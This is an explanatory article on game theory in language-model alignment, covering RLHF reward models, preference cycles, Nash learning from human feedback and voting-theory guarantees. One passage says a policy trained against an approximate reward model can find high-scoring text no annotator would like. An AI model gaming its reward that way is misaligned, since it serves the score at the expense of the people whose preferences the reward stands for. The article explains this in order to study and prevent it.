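# Game theory in the training, oversight and explanation of language models

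## The game theory and model training a reader needs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's gain depends on what the others do. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use it to study markets, evolution and auctions. A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token according to probabilities shaped by training. Researchers apply game theory to alignment, the work of getting a model to behave as people intend. They have posed several alignment problems as games: learning what people prefer, making a model resistant to attack, getting honest reports from people and models, judging claims that the judge cannot check alone, and explaining which parts of an input produced an output. In each case they choose the players and payoffs, work out what a solution would look like, and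 use it to guide how they train or examine the model.

### Games and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Nachbar (2023), in *Game Theory Basics I*, starts from rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. These are the payoffs of the player who picks the row:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
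|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs always add up to zero. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change which choice is best for that player, so a game whose payoffs always add up to 1 behaves just like a zero-sum game. Both are called constant-sum games.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock loses to an opponent who always picks paper. Players therefore need mixed strategies, which give each choice a probability; a pure strategy puts all the probability on a single choice. A language model also assigns probabilities to the text it could produce, and *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games* (Liu, Sun and Li, 2024) equates these probabilities with a mixed strategy.

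A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given opposing strategy. Suppose the opponent plays rock one time in six, paper one time in three and scissors half the time. Rock earns 1/6 on average, since it wins half the rounds and loses a third of them. Scissors also earns 1/6, and paper loses 1/3, so rock, scissors and any mixture of the two are best responses.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, provided the players may mix, or choose at random among their strategies. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players give each choice a probability of one third. Against that mixture, all three choices earn zero on average. In any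 equilibrium, a player mixes only over choices that earn the same on average.

For zero-sum games there is an older and stronger result, the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928. Let player 1 announce a mixed strategy, let player 2 reply as damagingly as possible, and let player 1 choose the announcement with the best worst case. Now reverse the order, so that player 2 announces and player 1 replies. With u for player 1's average payoff and s₁ and s₂ for the mixed strategies, the theorem says that both calculations arrive at the same number:

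max over s₁ of (min over s₂ of u(s₁, s₂)) = min over s₂ of (max over s₁ of u(s₁, s₂))

That number is the value of the game, and in rock-paper-scissors it is zero. An equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game therefore guarantees at least the value against any opponent, which is much of its appeal as a training target. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the probabilities, but not if the opponent sees which move was drawn before choosing a reply. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who sees the move can hold player 1 to −1 in every round.

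An equilibrium guarantees much less outside constant-sum games. In Nachbar's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 4 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium leaves both players with 1. An equilibrium is stable, but whether its outcome is good depends on the payoffs.

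Those payoffs have different sources in economics and model training. An experimenter can fix the prizes in a laboratory game, as Nachbar notes, but can't directly observe how much the subjects care about them. An engineer who trains a model specifies the payoff, and training changes the model to increase it. When the players include people, some payoffs are again hard to observe. For instance, annotators may have their own reasons to report one preference rather than another.

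### Leaders, mechanisms and coalitions

In a leader-follower game, one player commits to a strategy first, and the other sees it and gives its best response. The leader chooses with that response in mind, and the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Moving first with a visible pure strategy loses in rock-paper-scissors, but it can help in other games. One example is the model of two competing firms that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, simplified here by ignoring production costs. The price is 1 minus total output, and a firm's best response to a rival's output q is to produce (1 − q)/2. If the firms choose at the same moment, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If only the order of moves changes, so that one firm commits first, the leader can produce 1/2 and the follower responds with 1/4. The leader then earns 1/8 and the follower 1/16.

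A mechanism is a set of rules designed to produce the outcome the designer wants, even though the players are self-interested and know things the designer does not. The classic example is William Vickrey's 1961 sealed-bid auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid therefore affects whether they win but not the price they pay. If they bid more than the item is worth to them, they risk winning at a loss. If they bid less, they risk losing an item they could have bought for less than it is worth to them. Their best strategy is to bid their true valuation, and rules that make honesty the best strategy are called incentive-compatible.

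Cooperative game theory considers what each group of players, or coalition, could achieve by itself, rather than the players' individual moves, and asks how the players should divide what they achieve together. One answer is to give each player their Shapley value, which is their average contribution to the joint result over all orders in which the players could join. The rest of game theory is usually called "non-cooperative", a label Nachbar regrets because nothing in that theory rules out cooperation.

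### From comparisons to a trained policy

Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A model that has only been pretrained on large amounts of text makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening of a sentence about the US president in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about senators, gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests with good answers, teaches it to reply in the form of an answer. The resulting model usually serves as the reference policy, which later training should stay close to.

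Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with annotators comparing two responses to a prompt and marking the one they prefer. Lambert traces the method to problems that are hard to specify. For example, few people could write down what makes a reply tactful, but most can say which of two replies is more tactful.

The next step turns the comparisons into a reward model, which gives each single response a score. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, this is typically a small network on top of the last layer of a pretrained language model. What links scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and responses y and y′ with scores r(x, y) and r(x, y′), it assumes

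P(y preferred to y′) = exp(r(x, y)) / (exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding 5 to every score changes none of these probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that comparisons from the same labelling task were so strongly correlated that a single pass over a shuffled dataset made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fit its training examples at the expense of new ones.

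In the last step the policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the usual algorithm in the standard recipe. Left to itself this process goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation, learned from a limited set of responses. A policy that moves far enough from them can find text that scores highly and that no annotator would like. RLHF therefore subtracts a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference policy. The InstructGPT team charged it at every token, to limit this over-optimisation of the reward model. With π for the policy being trained and π_ref for the reference policy, the objective is to choose π so as to maximise

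average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts x and over responses y that π produces. The term KL(π, π_ref) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)). It is zero when the two policies agree.

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises the objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y given x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), so a given difference in score has a larger effect when the penalty is weak. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one gets 73% of their combined probability when β = 1 and more than 99.99% when β = 0.1.

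Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that same formula to express score differences in terms of the probabilities of the policy and the reference policy. It can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO still makes the Bradley-Terry assumption and still pulls the policy towards the reference policy.

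RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last of these suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result, while training relies on preferences for tasks where no such check exists.

### Consistent people, an inconsistent majority

Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and that the annotators fall into three groups.

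| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

Every annotator has a clear and consistent ranking. A beats B with 65% of the votes, because the 40% and 25% groups both rank A higher. B beats C with 75%, from the 40% and 35% groups. Consistency would then require A to beat C, but C beats A with 60%, from the 35% and 25% groups. Each majority consists of a different pair of groups, so the three results need not fit into one ranking.

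Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, call such a pattern by its established name, a Condorcet cycle. A Condorcet winner is an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others in one-to-one comparisons. A set of answers with a cycle can still have a Condorcet winner, but this one has none, because for every answer there is another that a majority prefers. If the 35% group instead ranked B over A over C, A would be a Condorcet winner, beating B with 65% and C with 75%. A dataset that pools all the comparisons contains the three percentages but not the groups behind them, so a reader can't tell from it how the cycle came about.

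The cycle has the shape of rock-paper-scissors, and the likeness becomes exact once the comparisons define a game. In a preference game each of two players submits a response, and its payoff is the probability that an annotator prefers that response to the other player's. With a tie counted as 50%, the row player's payoffs are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| **B** | 35% | 50% | 75% |
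| **C** | 60% | 25% | 50% |

The two players' payoffs always add up to 100%, so the game is constant-sum and the minimax theorem applies. Every pure strategy loses to another, so the equilibrium mixes all three answers, as in rock-paper-scissors. The shares are unequal because the winning margins differ.

### The jobs and their games

Two surveys give an overview of the field. One, *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers games that test a model's strategic ability, game-theoretic methods for understanding and training models, and game-theoretic models of how language models affect markets and society. Alignment work falls mostly under the second topic. Sun and colleagues find that training methods rely mainly on non-cooperative games, while cooperative game theory appears mostly in attempts to interpret a model's output.

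Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, concentrate on alignment after pretraining. They warn that preference learning has firmer formal guarantees than many studies of social interaction, simulation and long-term change. Their comparison of methods lists a result on whether a solution exists, or whether training approaches it, for all 14 methods that learn from general preferences. It lists such a result for only 8 of 16 methods built on interaction between models, including attacker-defender training, and for 3 of 15 in which values, opponents or environments evolve. These counts are generous because they include experimental observations as well as proofs.

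The last column below therefore names what designers aim for. Whether training gets there is a separate matter for each job.

| Job | Players | Payoff | Solution sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from preferences | Two policies, often versions of one model | Probability that an annotator prefers the player's response | Nash equilibrium |
| Learning from preferences with unequal roles | A leader and a follower, such as a policy and a reward model | Each player's own training objective, the leader's after the follower has responded | Stackelberg equilibrium |
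| Hardening a model against attack | A model that writes attacks and a model that responds to them | The attacker gains from unsafe responses, the defender from safe ones | Usually a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game |
| Getting honest reports | Annotators, groups of users, or models that assess answers | Benefit from the outcome, plus or minus a payment or score that depends on the reports | Incentive-compatible rules, under which truthful reporting is the best strategy |
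| Judging claims by debate | Two models that argue against each other before a judge | Winning the judge's verdict | An equilibrium in which the honest side wins |
| Checking a model's answers | A prover and a usually weaker verifier | The verifier gains from correct decisions, the prover from acceptance | An equilibrium in which the verifier accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones |
| Explaining an output | Parts of the input, such as words or documents | A number that measures the output, for division among the parts | Shapley value |

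## Checking whether one reward score can represent the preferences

Anyone who trains a model from comparisons must first choose whether to fit a reward model to them, as in standard RLHF, or a preference model. A preference model takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that an annotator prefers the first. A reward model uses less compute, and ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise its scores directly. But it is accurate only if one number per response can account for all the comparisons, and in the running example no such numbers exist.

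### What a score does with a cycle

If annotators compare each pair of answers equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores, shifted to average zero, are 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C, so B ranks first.

| Comparison | Share of annotators | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 48% |
| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

The fit is 17 points too low at every step round the cycle, and any scores that remove the error at one step increase it at another. The fitted scores agree with the majority on only one of the three pairs, whereas ranking A first, B second and C third would agree on two.

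*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by their average win rates, an order known in voting theory as the Borda ranking. B gets the highest score because it wins 55% of its comparisons on average, compared with 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C.

That order depends on which pairs the annotators saw. If they never compare one of the pairs, the model reproduces the other two percentages exactly and infers the third from them:

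| Pair left out | Fitted order | Prediction for that pair | Share of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C | A beats C with 85% | 40% |
| A and B | B, C, A | B beats A with 82% | 35% |
| B and C | C, A, B | C beats B with 74% | 25% |

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses the same three groups, with unspecified shares, to show that any of the answers can come first. A smaller imbalance can also change the winner. With the percentages above, A overtakes B once annotators see the pair A and B about 17% more often than each of the other pairs.

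In practice a policy generates the responses, so it also determines which pairs are common. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that as repeated rounds of training change the policy, the mix of responses changes too, and the old reward model no longer gives the best fit. A preference model has a separate target for each pair, the share of people who prefer one response to the other, and that share doesn't depend on how often the pair appears. The trained model's predictions are fully independent of how often pairs appear only if it has unlimited data and is flexible enough. With real data, a preference model is also less accurate on pairs it has rarely seen.

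If the Bradley-Terry assumption were true, any set of comparisons that linked all the responses would lead to the same scores, given enough annotators. Scores that change with the choice of pairs are therefore a sign that the assumption fits the preferences poorly.

Bradley-Terry can fit poorly even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Liu and colleagues use a weaker requirement, that the response the majority prefers in each pair has the higher score. They prove that, without ties, such a score exists exactly when there is no cycle. Bradley-Terry fitting can still fail to find one. Suppose 55% of annotators rank A over B over C, 35% rank B over C over A, and 10% rank C over B over A. Then 55% prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C, so there is no cycle and A is the Condorcet winner. But B's average win rate is 67.5% and A's is 55%, so the fitted scores put B first.

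### How to build a preference model

One design is a pairwise classifier, a language model with an extra output layer. The model takes the prompt and both responses as one text, and the extra layer converts its internal state at the last token into a probability that annotators prefer the first response. It learns from annotators' choices through supervised training.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that needs no further training. The prompt is a question about which of two numbered responses is better, and the probability that the model gives to the answer "1" serves as the preference. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with such a judge and then fine-tuning it on human comparisons.

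Both designs have to process every pair separately. To compare 64 responses with one another, a reward model runs 64 times, while a pairwise classifier runs 2,016 times, or 4,032 times if it reads each pair in both orders.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid most of this cost with their general preference model. It reads each response once and converts it to a vector, a short list of numbers. A fixed formula then compares the vectors. For two responses with vectors (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), the preference score is

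s = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

and the probability that the first response wins is 1/(1 + exp(−s)). If the second number is 1 for every response, s is just a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If both numbers can vary, the preferences can go round in a circle. Give A the vector (1, 0), B the vector (0, 0.62) and C the vector (−1.77, −0.41). The scores are then 0.62 for A over B, 1.10 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A, which correspond to 65%, 75% and 60%, the shares in the running example.

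If the vectors have more entries, the formula adds up several terms of this form. With enough terms, it can match any table of pairwise probabilities between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues train a version that scales every vector to length one, to keep training stable, and uses the prompt to set the weight of each term.

The model predicted every comparison correctly in a test on cycles constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. A Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63% correctly. The test pairs were new, but they came from the training data. The experiment shows that the model can learn cycles, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in real preferences.

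Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that, for any fixed vector length, some preference cycles are so complicated that the vector model can't also represent a response that beats every response in the cycle. They therefore add an ordinary reward score to the vector formula. A high enough score lets such a response beat the whole cycle, however complicated the cycle is.

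### Symmetry and position bias

A preference model should meet two conditions, which Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, write as

P(y preferred to y′) + P(y′ preferred to y) = 1
P(y preferred to y) = 1/2

The first condition makes the preference game constant-sum, and the second makes a response tie with itself. Shi and colleagues also show that if the learned model meets the second condition and puts every pair on the correct side of 50%, the game still selects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, even if the percentages are wrong.

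The vector formula always meets both conditions, because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of s, and a response compared with itself scores zero. Classifiers and prompted judges may not meet them, because they read one response before the other and the order can affect the result (position bias). Zhang and colleagues note that shuffling the order during training reduces the problem but leaves the output "still highly asymmetric".

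The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results. Suppose a judge gives A 80% when A comes first, and gives each response 50% when B comes first. The probabilities that A and B win when placed first add up to 130% instead of 100%. After averaging, A has 65% and B has 35%. Averaging always restores both conditions, but it can't reveal a preference if the judge ignores what the responses say. A judge that always chose the first response would end up at 50% on every pair.

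Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how far position bias explains inconsistent verdicts. They took three models at a time and had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare their responses in pairs, using instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, changing the order of the responses changed the winner of at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions. Averaging the verdicts from both orders, rather than picking one order at random, gave 17% to 44% fewer inconsistent sets of three verdicts for GPT-4-Turbo, but slightly more for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) on instructions where the order made no difference, so position bias doesn't explain all of the inconsistency.

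### How common cycles are

Liu and colleagues assume that at least three annotators each draw a ranking of n responses at random, either with all rankings equally likely or with some responses favoured by a limited amount. The probability of at least one cycle is then at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n), for positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it quickly approaches 1 as n grows.

This is weaker evidence about real preferences than it may seem. A hundred responses contain 161,700 sets of three, so even if only one set in 10,000 formed a cycle, there would be about 16 cycles. Liu and colleagues ran a simulation over all possible ways to divide annotators among the six rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. The result also depends on the limit on how far any response can be favoured. On a factual question, almost everyone may prefer the correct answers to the wrong ones,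 in which case random rankings describe their preferences poorly.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) illustrates the effect of searching many sets of three. It uses measurements such as accuracy, running time and output length, rather than people, as voters that rank language models. It finds at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but a single cycle among the many sets was enough for a subject to count.

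Xu and colleagues measured how often model judges' preferences among three models were inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo's were inconsistent on 4% of instructions when the models differed clearly in quality and on 8% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23%. Deciding the three comparisons by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles look mostly like guesswork. Both judges date from 2023, and the rates may not apply to newer ones. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions. This supports using a single score to rank whole models, but training involves choosing between responses to the same prompt, and cycles did appear in those comparisons.

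Human data are harder to interpret. Many preference datasets hold one preferred and one rejected response per prompt, and a single pair can't form a cycle. When annotators judge several similar items, they often contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. The median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. In PluriHarms, which collects judgements of harm, the figure was about a third. Some of these gaps may reflect real differences between the prompts, but annotators this inconsistent will produce apparent cycles by chance, even if their underlying preferences have none.

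*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, treats cycles as errors to repair. Its pipeline corrects or gives less weight to comparisons that form a cycle and contradict a reward model checked against human-verified examples. The resulting labels agreed with human judgement 84% of the time on subjective tasks, against 76% for purely human annotation. Repairing cycles is sensible if they are noise, but if they come from groups that disagree, as in the running example, it removes the disagreement from the data.

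Benchmarks suggest that a single score often represents preferences well enough. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better response, Zhang and colleagues report 82.3% for the general preference model and 74.9% for Bradley-Terry when both start from the small Gemma-2B. Starting from the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the two reach 91.9% and 90.6%. Huang and colleagues compared the two designs on the harder RewardBench 2 and found almost no gap for the larger model, with 70.10% for Bradley-Terry and 70.08% for the general preference model. Their own hybrid reached 70.95%. But these benchmarks measure how well a model picks out better responses, and a cycle of preferences has no best response. The results are therefore good evidence about tasks with right answers but not about prompts on which people disagree.

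### A test on one's own comparisons

A modest experiment can test whether a particular dataset contains preference cycles, which the general evidence doesn't settle. The experimenter samples prompts, generates three responses to each, and has many annotators compare all three pairs. Sets of three are enough because Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Human annotators see the responses in random order, and a model judge sees each pair in both orders. Repeating some comparisons with the same annotators shows how often they change their minds.

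Next, check whether two of the win rates predict the third. Write L(p) for log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of a probability p. Under Bradley-Terry,

L(P(A over C)) = L(P(A over B)) + L(P(B over C))

Xu and colleagues use this relation to measure inconsistency in judges. In the running example, 65% of annotators prefer A over B and 75% prefer B over C, so the relation predicts that 85% will prefer A over C, but 40% do. With 100 annotators per pair, each percentage has a sampling error of about five points, too small to plausibly explain a 45-point gap. The relation can also reveal a poor fit without a cycle. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which had a 68% win rate against Claude 3 Opus. The relation predicts the same win rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual rate was 72%.

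Noise alone can produce cycles, so a count of cycles means little without knowing roughly how many noise would produce. To estimate this, one can fit Bradley-Terry scores to the votes on each prompt, simulate the same number of votes from the fitted probabilities, and count the cycles in the simulated data. Only an excess over this count is evidence of cycles in the underlying preferences, and it is most convincing where the majorities are large.

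The final check is to train a reward model and a preference model on the same comparisons and test both on comparisons held back from training. Log loss is a suitable measure. It is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. In the running example, a coin toss scores 0.693, the Bradley-Terry fit 0.685 and the true percentages 0.628, so the reward model has learned almost nothing about these three answers. Refitting the reward model with some kinds of pair left out or counted twice also shows whether its top response depends on the mix of pairs. If the top response stays the same and the preference model has no clear advantage on the held-back comparisons, the reward model is the better choice because it needs less compute and is easier to train against. If the top response keeps changing, or the preference model predicts clearly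 better, the preference model is worth the extra compute.

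## Choosing what should count as the best policy

The obvious target for a reward model is the response with the highest score, but a preference model has no such target because how well a response does depends on what it is compared with. The designer has to decide which opponent the policy should do well against, and in the running example three reasonable choices lead to three different policies. The comparison below leaves out the KL penalty so that only the annotators' preferences matter.

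### Three targets for the same votes

Reward maximisation amounts to playing against a fixed opponent. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, B has the highest average win rate and therefore the highest score, so a policy that maximises the score always answers B. Always answering B is also the best response to an opponent that picks A, B and C equally often, but it does badly against an opponent that always answers A, because 65% of annotators prefer A to B.

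The Nash equilibrium protects against an opponent that knows the policy's probabilities. As in rock-paper-scissors, it has to mix all three answers, because an opponent could beat a mixture of only two by always giving the stronger one. Each answer must tie with the mixture on average. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. Measured in percentage points above 50%, the answers' results against the mixture are

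A: 15b − 10c = 0
B: 25c − 15a = 0
C: 10a − 25b = 0

The last line gives b = 0.4a and the middle line gives c = 0.6a. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the policy answers A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, which is 25 points for A, 10 for B and 15 for C. B has the best average record but the smallest probability, because A and C are the most closely matched pair.

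A leader that commits first faces a harder opponent, because the follower sees the leader's response before replying. Mixing responses no longer helps the leader, since the follower can pick the best reply to each one. The follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B, which leaves the leader with 40%, 35% and 25% of the votes respectively. The leader therefore always chooses A, which loses by the least. Pásztor and colleagues, who train a leader and a follower, build on a game of this kind.

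| Target | Policy | Against A, B and C in equal shares | Against an opponent that knows the probabilities | Against an opponent that sees the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Always B | 53.3% | 35% | 35% |
| Nash equilibrium | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | 50% | 50% | 34.5% |
| Leader | Always A | 51.7% | 40% | 40% |

If the preferences fitted the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest score would beat all the others, and all three targets would select it. The targets would agree only if the policy could put all its probability on one response. Munos and colleagues point out that maximising the score can conflict with maximising the win rate even when the Bradley-Terry model is exact. Suppose the only options are a policy whose responses always score 5 and a policy whose responses score 50 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average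 score, 20 against 5, but loses about 60% of comparisons.

### The Nash objective and its older names

Munos and colleagues call their approach Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that an annotator prefers a response from policy π to one from policy π′, averaged over prompts. The NLHF policy is the π that achieves

max over π of (min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′))

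Either player can limit the other to a 50% win rate by copying its policy, so the value of the game is 50%. The NLHF policy therefore wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. In practice each player also incurs a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and Munos and colleagues prove that the game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium.

The same solution had appeared much earlier in social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining individual preferences into a collective decision. Germain Kreweras proposed choosing a lottery over the candidates that no other lottery beats on average, and Peter Fishburn developed the idea under the name "maximal lotteries". Dudík and colleagues rediscovered it in 2015 in work on learning from comparisons and called it the von Neumann winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern,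 Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that NLHF coincides with a maximal lottery when there is a single prompt, a finite set of responses and no KL penalty.

In NLHF, A's payoff against B is its 65% win rate, while in a maximal lottery it is the majority margin, 65 − 35 = 30 points. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) note in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that one payoff is a rescaled and shifted version of the other, which leaves the equilibria unchanged. Results from decades of voting theory therefore carry over to NLHF. For a short list of responses, a standard linear program finds the equilibrium mixture. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, so training has to approach the equilibrium through self-play.

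### What the equilibrium guarantees

A method is Condorcet consistent if it selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. NLHF and a leader that commits to a response both have this property, because a Condorcet winner is the only response that wins at least 50% of the time against every other response. Reward maximisation lacks it, because another response can have a higher Bradley-Terry score than the Condorcet winner.

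Smith consistency extends the idea to cases without a Condorcet winner. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. A method is Smith consistent if it gives no probability to responses outside that set. All three answers in the running example belong to the Smith set.

Adding a fourth answer shows why the property matters. Suppose that in each of the three groups, 45% of annotators rank a new answer D first and the other 55% rank it last. D then loses to A, B and C by 45% to 55%, so it is outside the Smith set. The equilibrium gives D no probability and keeps the other shares at 50%, 20% and 30%. The leader now picks D because its worst result, 45%, is better than A's 40%, even though a majority prefers every other answer to D. Reward maximisation still picks B here, but its choice is easily changed in another way.

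Language models often produce several versions of the same answer. If the designer adds a paraphrase of B that annotators like exactly as much as the original, A's average win rate rises to 56.7%, because A now has two opponents that it beats. B's average falls to 53.3%, so reward maximisation switches to A. At equilibrium, the two versions of B share the 20% that B had alone. Halpern and colleagues warn that this robustness holds only for exact copies. If annotators prefer the paraphrase even slightly, and it does equally well against A and C, the paraphrase gets the whole 20% and the original gets nothing.

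These guarantees don't depend on using the win probability itself as the payoff. Shi and colleagues let the payoff be any function Ψ of that probability and ask which functions preserve each property. Condorcet consistency holds exactly when

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2

A response that wins the majority must therefore earn at least as much as a tie, and one that loses must earn less. For Smith consistency, a payoff that is continuous at 1/2 must also satisfy

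Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2)

This makes one player's gain over a tie equal to the other's loss. Any payoff that meets these conditions also produces a mixture whenever there is no Condorcet winner.

The log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)), are one such payoff. Under Bradley-Terry they equal the difference between two scores, so this version of the game generalises RLHF. In the running example it changes the mixture only slightly, to 52% A, 19% B and 29% C. A cruder payoff of 1 for any majority win and −1 for any loss also keeps both properties, but makes each answer a third of the mixture. The theorems therefore determine which answers can appear, while their frequencies depend on the payoff chosen.

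### Why the mixture doesn't mirror the population

Munos and colleagues argue that mixed answers better reflect diverse preferences. In their example, a population contains three types of people in nearly equal numbers, and their combined preferences over three responses form a cycle. The equilibrium gives each response a probability of about one third. Reward maximisation produces a single response, which changes when one type's share of the population rises from slightly below a third to slightly above.

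The running example supports this argument less well. B is the first choice of 35% of annotators but gets 20% of the probability, while C is the first choice of 25% and gets 30%. Suppose 5% of all annotators switch from ranking B over C over A to ranking A over B over C. A's probability stays at 50%, B's falls to 10%, and C's rises to 40%, even though everyone who switched now ranks C lower than before. The probabilities are chosen to balance the winning margins, so they need not follow the sizes of the groups.

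The equilibrium also changes smoothly only while the cycle lasts. If support for A against C rose from 40% to just under 50%, the mixture would approach 62.5% A and 37.5% C. Just above 50%, A becomes a Condorcet winner and its probability jumps to 100%. Whenever there is a Condorcet winner, even one that beats its only rival by 51% to 49%, the equilibrium gives the minority's preferences no weight.

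Xiao and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in 2024, called preference matching. Under Bradley-Terry, a matching policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the response's score. If people split 51% to 49% between two responses, the policy produces them in the same ratio. Xiao and colleagues achieved this with a small change to the RLHF objective. Preference matching suits reward-based training because KL-penalised RLHF already produces probabilities that depend exponentially on the scores.

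Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff meeting three conditions can make the target policy the preference game's only equilibrium for every possible target. When the two responses differ, the payoff must be a smooth function of the ratio between their target probabilities, which is all that can be learned from a comparison under Bradley-Terry. When the responses are the same, the payoff must be a constant. Neither the function nor the constant may depend on the number of possible responses.

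The proof uses the fact that such an equilibrium must leave the opponent indifferent between all responses. If a little target probability moves from one response to another, the opponent's average payoff must change by the same amount whichever response it gives. A fixed rule that uses only two responses at a time can't meet this condition for every target.

There is a way around the theorem. With n possible responses, the designer can set the first player's payoff to n − 1 when both players give the same response, and otherwise to minus the odds that an annotator prefers the opponent's response. The target is then an equilibrium, and Shi and colleagues accept this design as a solution if payoffs may depend on n. The design is impractical for text, because n is enormous and unknown. It is also unclear what a policy should match when preferences form a cycle, because there are then no Bradley-Terry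 scores to define the target.

### How much average utility each target can lose

Voting properties take no account of how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much benefit users receive on average. They assume that each user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response, and that the user's choices follow a personal Bradley-Terry model:

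P(user prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(y) − u(y′))))

Here β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. It is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which is usually also written β. A user who compares the best possible response with the worst picks the best 73% of the time when β = 1 and 99% of the time when β = 4.6.

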